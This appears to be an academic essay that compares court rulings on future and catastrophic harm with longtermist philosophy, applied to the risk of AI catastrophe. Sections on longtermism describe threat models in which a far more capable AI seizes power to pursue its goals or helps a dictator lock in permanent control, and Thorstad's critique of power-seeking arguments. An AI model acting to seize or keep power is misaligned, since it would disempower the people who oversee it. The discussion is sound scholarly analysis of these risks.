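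In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. His main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price suggests the record of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

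He also explains why the two sides of the argument need not carry equal burdens of proof. Emergency wards treat many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If wrongly dismissing a warning about AI could lead to eight billion deaths, those who want to dismiss it should carry the heavier burden.

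Price's principle is close to the German sliding scale, but he says less about which warnings qualify. He answers the worry that it would forbid almost anything by relying on expertise. The warnings about AI come from leading scientists in the field, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. In the collider case, by contrast, most physicists thought the disaster impossible, and the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it. But Price concedes that major figures in AI stand on both sides. Their disagreement is enough to show that the danger deserves investigation, but a judge can't use it to determine how large the danger is.

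Judges have rarely had to weigh the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a charity, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. In *Musk v. OpenAI* (2026), the judge restricted testimony about human extinction, including that of Russell, an expert witness. Jurors could decide what OpenAI's founders had promised, and whether its leaders had kept those promises, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. The restriction was a ruling on relevance, so it is not evidence that the judge thought the risk was small.

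A criminal trial could raise the question more directly. San Francisco prosecutors charged members of the protest group Stop AI who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The natural defence for such protesters is necessity, which excuses a minor crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under California law, a defendant must show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avert, and reasonably believed she needed to act.

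A jury might well find a fear of AI reasonable when prominent scientists share it. The other requirements are harder to meet. Blocking a door for an afternoon does not stop a company from training a model, and a protester can still lobby, vote or sue. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused the necessity defence to people who had thrown fake blood around a tax office to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity never covers breaking an unrelated law to protest against a policy, partly because Congress can always change the policy. That ruling does not bind California's own courts, but its reasoning applies to protests of this kind. The emergency requirement is also a problem, as in the Swiss reactor cases, because a danger that builds up over years may not look like an emergency until it is too late to prevent it.

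### When there is no second chance

Courts can ordinarily set a high threshold of proof because mistakes can be remedied later. If a court wrongly lets a factory open, the neighbours can sue for damages if the smoke makes them ill, and regulators can learn from the mistake. Kersten, drawing on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, describes modern societies as having a kind of contract about risk, under which people may take risks that someone can control or compensate. A catastrophe that kills most people breaks both conditions, because nobody could pay for the harm or use the lesson.

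Requiring imminence therefore makes no sense for such harms, since the requirement exists to let people wait for better evidence. A fixed minimum probability is nearly as bad. If a court ignored every risk below 1 per cent, it would ignore ten separate projects that each had a 0.5 per cent chance of ending humanity, even though their combined chance would be nearly 5 per cent.

Some threshold is still necessary, because anyone can describe a disaster. Someone might claim that without the collider humanity will miss a discovery that would have saved it from an asteroid. A judge who acted on both this claim and the claim that the collider would cause a catastrophe, however improbable they were, would have to order CERN both to run the collider and to shut it down. The German judges were right to require a coherent warning first and only then lower the required probability. Their later requirement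 in *Neubauer* of "sufficiently reliable" indications of irreversible harm follows the same pattern.

The coherence test, however, requires a warning to be consistent with the accepted knowledge of the field, so a court applying it will miss a danger that could exist only if that knowledge is wrong. A court can hardly do better, although Johnson's questions about the people behind a safety claim may help it see where the accepted view rests on habit or self-interest.

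The other weak point is that claimants may not have access to the evidence they need. The collider's critics could read CERN's reports and the published physics. People who live beside a reactor, or who fear a company's unreleased AI system, may be unable to explain how the harm would happen because the operator has not released the relevant tests. The 2010 order partly addresses this problem by obliging the state to exhaust the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis whenever it supports research of this kind. If the state has not done so, a claimant's incomplete account should count for more, and the operator should have to supply what is missing before it goes ahead.

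## What does longtermism say, and how strong is the case against it?

The German judges who rejected the collider complaint held that the size of a feared disaster could not make up for a missing explanation of how it would happen. Longtermists give size far more weight, arguing that so many people may live after us that even a tiny reduction in the chance of catastrophe can matter more than anything else a society could spend its money on.

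The fullest statement of the argument is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They defend two versions of aggregative longtermism, which they call strong longtermism. The first is that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best or nearly best for the far future, meaning everything more than about a century away. The second is that people ought to choose those options.

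### A hundred trillion lives and a one-in-a-billion chance

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated malaria nets as their benchmark for helping people in the near future. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100, and few well-tested programmes do better. Their argument succeeds only if some other use of the money can be expected to do many times more good in the far future.

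They first estimate how many people will live in the future. If humanity lasts a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, 10^14 people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. They consider this figure very cautious, because settling other planets or creating conscious computer programs would allow far more lives, and their main estimate is 10^24. These are expected numbers, which weight each possible future by its probability, so a very long future can account for most of the total even if it is unlikely. An even chance that humanity dies out soon would only halve the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years would multiply the cautious figure by about 100.

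Now suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion:

10^14 lives × 1/10^9 = 10^5 lives = 100,000 lives

By this calculation, the project does as much good as saving 100,000 people for certain. Saving that many with malaria nets would cost $400 million, so the project does more good per dollar if it costs less than that.

The sum gives a life in 10,000 years the same weight as a life today. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend this in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, arguing that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. The longtermist case needs this premise because it would fail under even a modest yearly discount on later welfare. The best argument for a discount is that parents may favour their own children, so perhaps a generation may favour its contemporaries. But this partiality would have to be extreme to change the conclusion. If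 a distant life counted for only a hundredth of a present one, the project would still be worth 1,000 lives.

The effects must also last. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the foreseeable effects of some decisions fade with time, so they look for "persistent states", which tend to continue for a very long time once they begin. Extinction is one, because a species does not come back, and human survival is another. An action that makes the better state more likely has effects that do not fade.

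All this concerns which options are best, but people are often morally permitted to do less than the best, and some acts with good results are wrong. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add an argument about obligation. They say a person ought to choose an option that is at least close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the best option requires comparatively little sacrifice from her, and it does not require anyone to do something seriously wrong. They think these conditions hold when a rich society or an ordinary donor decides which causes to support. They deny that their argument could justify atrocities, partly because there is almost always a morally acceptable way to achieve nearly as much.

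### How AI became the leading concern

Greaves and MacAskill compare three ways of protecting the far future with malaria nets. The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100, for three estimates of how many people are still to come:

| Use of the money | 10^14 lives to come | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding dangerous asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
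| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the cautious estimate, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. That lowers the absolute risk by one in 100,000, which saves a billion lives in expectation, or one per dollar.

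They admit that no hard evidence supports these figures. The 0.1 per cent is well below the 5 per cent median in a survey of 352 AI researchers, but the effect of the spending is a guess. The asteroid estimate uses astronomical data and a projected cost of at most $1.2 billion for finding the remaining large asteroids. It is the best-supported estimate, but it fails on cautious assumptions about the future, while the AI estimate succeeds on them but depends mostly on judgement.

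AI also fits the idea of a persistent state unusually well. Greaves and MacAskill warn that an AI system far more capable than humans might take power because power would help it pursue its goals. They also warn that a dictator might use such a system to defeat every rival, then hand control to a machine that would uphold his ideology indefinitely. Either regime could last as long as civilisation does.

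Their last reason was neglect. In 2021 only one major foundation made the problem a focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year. Neglect matters because donors usually fund the best projects first, and Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future. The world spends far less than that, but the field has grown. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists government institutes, company laboratories and university centres that now work on the problem.

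### A hundred million weak claims

Some critics accept the argument's numbers but deny that adding them up settles what to do, while others accept that method but think the numbers are wrong.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, uses a simple case to explain why many philosophers distrust aggregation, or adding up different people's harms. An unconscious man lies on a railway line, and a bystander can save him by stopping the train, which will make everyone on board very late. It seems she must stop it, however many passengers there are. Nobody suffers the sum of all the delays, so the sum should not outweigh a death.

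She then applies the idea to AI. A donor can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that lowers the risk of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The catastrophe would kill all hundred million people in a country. On average the research saves 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

Each patient will die without help, while the research lowers each of the hundred million people's risk of death by only one in two million. If the donor compares people one at a time, the patients have much stronger claims. Some philosophers let claims add up when they are similar in weight, but Curran argues that these claims differ too much. Someone who sees a child choking across the road should cross to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. If so, people should not cite such tiny risks to themselves as a reason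 not to save someone from near-certain death.

The donor could instead count the deaths he expects to prevent. That would favour the research if the hundred million people faced separate risks, as they do with ordinary illnesses, because it would actually save about 50 of them. But in an AI catastrophe either all of them die or none do, and there is a 99.99995 per cent chance that the research saves nobody.

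Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that the problem lies in the step from what is best to what one ought to do. High stakes can override ordinary moral limits, as when someone lies to save ten lives. But in that case, each of the ten has a stronger claim than the person who is lied to. Preventing an astronomical number of broken fingernails would not justify leaving one person to die.

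Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of thinking would excuse too much. A Briton fighting in the Second World War, or a citizen voting in an election, brings each other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet some people in these positions clearly have a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that small claims do count and give way only when they compete with a grave one, so a citizen should vote unless voting means leaving someone to die.

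Heikkinen has the better argument in that exchange, but Curran raises a stronger objection to her own reasoning, which is that it would also condemn much ordinary preparation for natural disasters. She concludes that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man on the line and let us guard against catastrophes.

Her argument seems to go wrong when many deaths happen together. A hundred million people dying at once is at least as bad as the same number dying separately, yet on her account the link between the deaths weakens people's claims to be protected from them. The German courts' sliding scale has the opposite effect, requiring the state to act on smaller probabilities as the possible harm grows. Her objection is much stronger when longtermists offer many people a small benefit, such as slightly higher incomes for a million years.

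The objection does not depend on when people live, since Curran's hundred million could all be alive today. Curran also argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that longtermism largely conflicts with contractualism, the theory that people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected.

### Is it good to create happy people?

Most of the 100,000 lives in the sum would never begin, so no one would lose them. Many philosophers think we ought to avoid creating miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. On that view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the trillions who never existed would add nothing to the loss. Heikkinen argues more modestly that even if coming into existence benefits a person, it probably benefits her less than escaping extreme poverty would.

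Greaves and MacAskill reply that even people who see no value in adding lives can care about AI risk. If a machine or a dictator takes permanent control, a huge population may still exist, and the only question is how well its members live. The reply is good, but different people would exist with and without the takeover, so it needs some way around the non-identity problem. It also doesn't cover extinction from an asteroid or engineered virus, which would leave nobody whose life could go better or worse.

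Other theories count new people as valuable but do not just add up their welfare. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by how well off people are on average. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create any number of extra people at 1.5. Creating the extra people produces more total welfare if there are enough of them. But it always leaves the average below 1.5, while helping the existing people raises it to 2, so average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people however many others we could create.

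Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this changes once the average includes everyone our choice does not affect, such as people and animals of the past. If there are 10^15 such beings with an average welfare of zero, raising the 10 billion from 1 to 2 lifts the overall average by about 0.00001. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.0015, 150 times as much. Because the unaffected population is so large, each new person at a given welfare level moves the average by nearly the same amount, so the average behaves like a sum. They prove similar results for several other theories, including some that care about equality.

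The proofs are mathematically sound, but their result depends on the background population. Under average utilitarianism, new lives improve the world only if they are better than the background average, and nobody knows what that average is. The view also implies that the value of human survival depends on how pleasant life was for prehistoric mice, which is strange. The proofs do not refute Curran's argument, because they are about ranking whole outcomes and her argument is about what we owe to individuals.

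### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Someone willing to add up lives may still refuse to multiply them by tiny probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives on average, so expected value favours it, even though the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory that always accepts such gambles fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

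Their theoretical reply draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who construct a chain of gambles that starts with a certain benefit, with each later gamble offering a slightly smaller chance of a much larger one. Anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must refuse at some step. At that step she turns down an increase in the benefit, however large, to avoid a drop in its probability, however small. This is a real objection to refusing, but it shows only that both positions have unappealing consequences, and many people will still find it easier to refuse somewhere along the chain than to let the thousand die.

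The practical reply to the charge of fanaticism is better. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of about one in a million, roughly the chance of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and we don't consider them fanatical. A society that spends a billion dollars to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000 is acting on a larger probability than that. The reply is weaker for individuals, because a donor who gives $10,000 to the same programme changes the risk by about one in ten billion.

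Attempts to build a cautious alternative have had mixed results. *Mini summaries of GPI papers* describes a theory that ignores sufficiently unlikely outcomes but still rates improving the far future as infinitely better than improving the present, so it does little to avoid fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, since it gives extra weight to avoiding disasters. But survival is also a gamble, because a long future might contain terrible suffering. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) examines the claim that caution on behalf of later people therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction, and doubts it.

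### Effects that nobody can foresee

The first objection to the numbers is that we know too little about the long-term effects of our actions. Someone who stops for petrol may, by delaying other drivers, eventually change who is born. The results may be very good or very bad, but she has no reason to expect one more than the other, so she can ignore them. Greaves and MacAskill give this answer for trivial choices.

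AI safety research is a harder case because there are specific reasons to expect both benefit and harm. It may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also make dangerous systems easier to sell and so speed up their development. Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other, so we can't assume they cancel out. Suppose we know only that a project's effect on extinction risk is somewhere between a cut of one in a billion and an increase of one in a billion. Multiplied by 10^14 future lives, that is anywhere from 100,000 lives saved to 100,000 lost. A larger future population would widen this range in both directions, and we still wouldn't know whether the project helps or harms.

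History also gives reason for doubt, since longtermists in the Middle Ages might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill, who discuss this example, answer that people can act only on what they know, and can assign some probability to possibilities they have not thought of. They also find it too pessimistic to suppose that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They add that if we know too little now, a society can fund research or save money for later use.

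This seems right for AI safety work as a whole, since people who study how systems fail are more likely to prevent failures than to cause them. It is less convincing for a particular project or law, because it is often easy to see how one could plausibly backfire. The direction of the effect is clearest for asteroid detection, since finding asteroids earlier can hardly increase the danger, but the expected benefit there is also the smallest.

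### How long will humanity last?

Thorstad, who edited the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, accepts the method for the sake of argument but disputes the size of the future. A simple model in Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* suggests that a very high risk of extinction weakens the case for trying to prevent it. Many people who fear extinction think the risk is that high, and they usually assume that this strengthens their case.

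Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, so preventing extinction now secures about that many centuries of life. If 10 billion people live in each, cutting this century's risk by one in a billion is worth 10/r lives:

| Risk in each century | Expected centuries | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 lives |
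| 1% | 100 | 1,000 lives |
| 20% | 5 | 50 lives |

The figure of 100,000 lives therefore depends on the risk staying at about one in 10,000 per century for a million years. Someone who expects a continuing risk of 20 per cent per century should count only 50 lives. The AI estimate of 100 lives per $100 would fall to about 0.05. That is still twice as good as malaria nets, but strong longtermism needs a benefit many times greater.

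Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies ignoring continuing risk as one of three errors. Another is confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over all time. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is about one in 10^969, and preventing one disaster hardly changes that. The third is assuming that the population will stay near the most its environment can support, although birth rates tend to fall as countries grow richer.

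Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there. They don't have to be sure of this, because even a 1 per cent chance that the risk will soon settle at 0.01 per cent a century makes the cut worth about 1,000 lives.

The arithmetic in that reply is correct, but it weakens the answer to the fanaticism objection. A billion dollars spent on AI safety had a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If, even then, there is only a 1 per cent chance of the long future that makes prevention so valuable, the chance of securing that future is one in ten million, which is smaller than the risk cyclists wear helmets against. The longtermist case must therefore rely on either a confident forecast of lasting safety or a very small probability.

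The most likely cause of lasting safety would be advanced AI that people had learned to control, so the argument again depends largely on AI. Thorstad's 2026 paper questions the standard reason for expecting an AI takeover, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power. He points out that money would help him reach his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he cares about other things. He argues that catastrophe follows only if AI systems care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused.

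Thorstad has found a gap in the argument, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do when pursuing a goal on its own. His objection also doesn't apply to the dictator, who needs only an AI system that obeys him. Thorstad's doubts are a good reason to lower an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, but a weaker reason to think the chance is below the 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

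Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism. These arguments may show that a society's next billion dollars would do the most good if spent on the far future, but not the expansive claim that it should move a large part of its resources there, since the best projects may run out quickly. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. A government needs only the minimal form to justify funding a research institute, but it needs the expansive form to justify stopping a whole industry for the sake of the far future.

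## Can court rulings show what is right, as well as what is lawful?

Greaves and MacAskill argue openly about what is good and then about what people ought to do, whereas judges decide whether someone has broken a constitution, a statute or a treaty. A government weighing the risks of AI might admire the German court's reasoning about the carbon budget and still ask why it should follow it, since Article 20a binds only Germany.

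Drigo's *Future Generations in Climate Litigation* describes the "migration" of the idea of future generations from a moral context to a judicial one. Anyone who uses the rulings as a guide to ethics has to move that idea back into a moral context.

### Reasons in public

Judges have to publish their reasons, and the losing side has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in them. Julia Sebutinde, vice-president of the International Court of Justice, joined its unanimous climate opinion but wrote separately to criticise her colleagues for largely avoiding the part of the question about future generations. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, agrees with her but points out that her own opinion extends the duty to prevent environmental harm to people not yet born without explaining why, a gap that a later court can address.

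Judges also see some of their rules fail. The promise to pay every Manville claimant in full failed within two years, and a court later approved paying all claimants the same percentage of their claims instead. Philosophers criticise each other just as hard but rarely get this kind of feedback. However, judges get it only once the harm has happened. No judge will learn whether the dose limits for Yucca Mountain were wise, and if a rule failed to prevent extinction, nobody would be left to revise it.

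John Rawls gave a different reason to value the way courts argue. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that officials who use state power over people of many faiths and philosophies should justify it with reasons that all of them could reasonably accept. He called this public reason and treated a supreme court as its best example. By this standard, a judge may argue that one decade should not use up nearly the whole carbon budget, but not that God or utilitarianism requires this limit. The strongest form of longtermism is harder to defend this way, because much of its case depends on the disputed view that adding happy people makes the world better. But public reason is a standard for justifying the use of power, so a moral view that many citizens reasonably reject could still be true.

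The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed in the 1990s that judges often agree on a result, and on a modest rule to support it, without agreeing on the theory behind it. He called these incompletely theorised agreements, and rulings on future generations fit the term well. The German and European courts hold that unborn people have no rights yet, while the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a July 2025 opinion, saw an emerging trend towards recognising them as rights holders. But all three courts told states not to leave future generations a disproportionate burden.

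Such an agreement is useful because it can hold despite deep disagreement, but it may fail in a new kind of case, where each person has to rely on her own theory. Suppose three judges agree on the carbon budget, one because she cares about fair shares, another because he wants to prevent suffering and the third because she thinks humanity should continue. If they then had to consider a risk of painless extinction, they might well disagree about whether anything beyond the deaths of living people is at stake.

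### How much does agreement between courts prove?

If courts in several countries reach the same answer, that might be evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each court has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no moral question correctly, and we have no view of our own. If five courts agree after thinking independently, the chance that they are right is about 88 per cent. If four of them copied the first, it is still 60 per cent. But if each court is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they all share a prejudice, agreement makes it less likely that they are right. If each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, five independent courts that agree have only a 12 per cent chance.

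The climate rulings are far from independent of one another. The German judges cited the Dutch ones, the European judges cited the German ones, and Lawrence notes that the Inter-American court built on the European judgment. Judges and philosophers did not reach their agreement independently either, because Brown Weiss drew on Rawls when she developed the principles of intergenerational equity.

The rulings on Raby Castle, the Manville trust and Goa's ore are better evidence, because they did not arise from a climate movement. They are still related, since all three courts belong to the common-law tradition. But the cases involved very different property and people, and each court refused to let whoever came first use up something that others had a claim to. That agreement makes the principle more credible, though it doesn't show how much the first users must leave.

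Court rulings also cover a skewed sample of disputes, because judges hear only those that someone can afford to bring. A claimant can lose simply because they lacked standing or because the judges deferred to parliament. When the German court left the emission amounts allowed up to 2030 in force, it did not hold that they were morally adequate.

### Laws that judges did not choose

In April 1851 the authorities in Boston arrested Thomas Sims, who had escaped from slavery in Georgia. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, disliked slavery but held that the Fugitive Slave Act was constitutional and refused to free Sims, who was soon sent back to Georgia. Sims had able lawyers, and Shaw published careful reasons that relied on precedent. Features like these make courts seem trustworthy, but they did not prevent an atrocity in this case.

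Procedure therefore cannot show that a ruling is morally right. The argument inside the ruling might, and one way to find out is to ask whether it still holds without the legal text. The Yucca Mountain argument does not, because it depended on five words in an energy act. The German judges' treatment of the Paris goal as binding on parliament also depends on German law. But their point that an early start makes later cuts less painful holds without a constitution, as does the collider judges' demand for an explanation that others can check.

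A philosopher could have made either of these arguments, but court records also show how lawyers with something to lose attacked them on the facts of particular cases. That is a reason to take the arguments seriously, but not to treat them as settled.

### Positivists and interpretivists

Shaw's decision divides legal theorists. Legal positivists hold that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as who enacted a rule and whether officials accept it. The positivist H. L. A. Hart used the term "rule of recognition" for the shared standard by which officials identify valid law. On the positivist view, sending Sims back was lawful even though it was wicked. Interpretivists, who follow Ronald Dworkin, hold that judges must read the law in the way that fits past decisions and gives them the best moral justification. Dworkin argued that judges who enforced the Act had misunderstood the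 law, because the principles of liberty behind the American constitution counted against it.

Climate cases have revived the dispute. The rights that Dutch and Swiss claimants relied on come from a 1950 treaty that does not mention the climate, and Article 20a of the German constitution does not specify how much one generation must leave the next. Judges who fill such gaps seem to be making moral choices. Tim Eicke, the only judge to dissent on the main finding in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, thought his colleagues had gone beyond what treaty interpretation allows.

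Cheong, in *Bending the Arc of Law*, argues that positivism and intergenerational justice can be reconciled in two ways. First, judges can apply existing clauses in light of climate science and justify each ruling as a good-faith reading of the text. This fairly describes what the German judges did, and most positivists could accept it, since few of them deny that judges use moral judgment where the text doesn't settle a case.

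Cheong's second proposal, that positivism itself should change so that the rule of recognition includes long-term sustainability, is less convincing. If officials come to treat sustainability as a test of valid law, it is one under ordinary positivism, and the theory doesn't need to change. If they do not, even severe environmental damage does not make sustainability part of the law, and anyone who insists that it does is no longer a positivist.

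The dispute affects where to look for moral evidence in a ruling. A positivist will look mainly at gaps in the law, such as the point where a judge must decide what makes a burden "excessive". An interpretivist will find a moral argument throughout the ruling, though it will be shaped to fit the history of one legal system. Germany's Basic Law was written in 1949 in reaction to a dictatorship, and an argument that suits it may not suit a country with a different past. On either view, someone outside the legal system still has to judge the moral argument for herself.

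### Does "future generations" hide the living?

Stephen Humphreys of the London School of Economics objects to the rulings' use of the phrase "future generations". In *Against future generations*, he argues that the phrase obscures more than it explains, and that it lets people appear to accept a responsibility towards an abstract future while they abandon "concrete urgent existing responsibilities" to people alive today. He examines how ideas of sacrifice and legacy, scenarios of the future, and discounting encourage this.

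Suppose, for example, that a government raises heating charges by €500 a year per household to cut emissions sooner. A family with an income of €20,000 loses 2.5 per cent of it, and a family with €100,000 loses 0.5 per cent. A comparison between generations counts only the total paid by the present generation, which would be the same if the richer family had covered the whole bill.

In their reply, *In Defence of Future Generations*, Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023) draw on Indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that the discussion is broader than Humphreys suggests. They think it has "emancipatory power", because it can help to reshape international law around solidarity across both time and place. Lawrence wrote a second reply, and Humphreys answered both in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023). In *No Future for Future Generations*, Jones (2025) calls the concept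 of future generations "deeply exclusionary", because lawyers imagine only some humans, and no other species, as the future. But Jones wants to repair the concept, partly by drawing on Indigenous understandings of it. Pinto e Netto worries that granting rights to future generations may strengthen power relations that already harm vulnerable groups.

The German ruling gives Humphreys some support. The judges considered how to divide freedom fairly between Germans in the 2020s and the 2030s, but the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost their case. According to Lawrence, the International Court of Justice may have avoided discussing future generations because emphasising them could seem to favour rich countries over developing ones.

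Yet in most of the successful climate cases, the claimants were living people, and the cuts they sought would help others alive today. A Bangladeshi farmer in 2040 benefits from every tonne that Germany does not emit, however the judges worded their rulings. Humphreys's objection is therefore stronger against how governments share the cost of protecting the future than against the decision to protect it. The Inter-American Court tried to address this concern by saying that climate action should avoid disproportionate burdens on "both future and present generations".

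### What lawyers and the public think

The legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter have studied whether people want the law to protect future generations. They surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. About 89 per cent were professors and 80 per cent were at least somewhat liberal, according to a summary by Harris. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* reports that 68 per cent saw a reasonable legal basis, under existing doctrine, for giving standing to people living up to 100 years from now, and 51 per cent saw one for people living later than that.

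The academics were also asked whether the law can feasibly and predictably influence the world more than 100 years ahead. About three-quarters said yes, and 41 per cent said the same about 1,000 years. Their confidence was 84 per cent for climate change and 56 per cent for AI, the lowest of the seven issues that the institute lists.

For the public, Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 1,061 American adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects the welfare of nine groups and how much it should, and then said which groups should be able to sue in at least some cases. These are the results for six of the groups:

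| Group | Protection now | Protection wanted | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 61% |
| People born within 100 years | 34 | 70 | 44% |
| People abroad | 39 | 68 | 71% |
| People living after that | 25 | 63 | 41% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 67% |

A later survey, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), covered 2,938 people in ten countries, including Chile and South Korea. Participants again wanted more protection for future people, and in some lawmaking scenarios they put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today.

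Martinez and Winter (2022) conclude in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* that protecting the long-term future through law is "a democratic mandate". The American figures do not support a claim that strong. Participants wanted more protection for eight of the nine groups, but the question did not make them choose between groups. They ranked people of the distant future well below their living compatriots, whereas aggregative longtermism gives every life equal weight. Most also did not want to let future people sue, which fits a state duty to protect future people better than a right that they hold.

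Voters who would have to pay may answer differently. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later, 59 per cent approved one that relied on subsidies.

Martínez and Winter (2023), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, also say that their findings bear on whether legal longtermism is valid as a theory of law. The academics' answers are some evidence of what the law might allow, although few courts have granted such standing. Neither survey can show that a moral view is true, since large majorities have been wrong before. Opinion data is more useful for judging whether people would accept a policy and whether it would last beyond the next election.

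### Terms for a fair comparison

The choice of test could easily bias a comparison of the courts' approach with longtermism. Courts exist partly to make decisions that the losers will accept, so they would do well if judged on acceptance, while a test of consistency would favour longtermism because philosophers work to make their principles consistent. Courts also decide the least that a state must do, whereas longtermists ask what would be best. To compare them fairly, we can treat both as advice to a government that must decide how much people should give up now to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Five criteria then seem fair to both.

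The first is justification. A framework should rest on premises that people can examine and have reason to accept, and it should explain the hard cases, including what is bad about extinction. Pointing out that a statute requires something doesn't justify it in this sense, and neither does an exact calculation whose inputs nobody can defend.

A framework should also give enough guidance that two conscientious officials with the same facts would reach roughly the same decision about whether to allow a system, delay it or attach conditions. It fails if it allows any system as long as an official has written a memo about it, or if the decision it produces reverses whenever someone changes a guess within the plausible range.

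Evidence about AI risk is disputed, and companies hold much of it. A good framework should let decision-makers act on serious warnings before there is proof and dismiss invented ones. It should also set out who must produce the missing information, and allow decisions to change when it becomes available.

Fairness to the living addresses Humphreys's objection. The framework must account for patients waiting for a medicine that AI might help to find, and workers whose jobs depend on a delayed product. It must also account for how the burden is divided between rich and poor, and between countries that build AI and countries that do not.

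Finally, a decision's legitimacy depends on whether the people it burdens had a say in it and can challenge it later. A parliament could make either framework legitimate by adopting it in an ordinary vote, but the vote would not make the framework any better justified.

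## What would the courts' tests ask of a decision about AI risk?

Courts have not yet had to decide whether a government does enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and no single ruling contains every standard that judges have applied to future harm. Six questions nevertheless recur in the rulings, and together they make up the courts' approach:

| Question | Where judges asked it |
|---|---|
| Are there reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm? | The German collider order, *Neubauer* |
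| Is there a publicly set goal? | *Urgenda*, *Neubauer*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* |
| Does acting now use up later options? | *Neubauer*, the French waste-store ruling |
| Are burdens spread over time, with steps fixed in advance? | *Neubauer*, the South Korean climate ruling |
| Is "others will do it anyway" an excuse? | *Urgenda*, *Neubauer* |
| Is an accountable body deciding and revising? | *Neubauer*, *KlimaSeniorinnen* |

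American courts, which mostly deferred to agencies or dismissed cases on standing, would ask much less.

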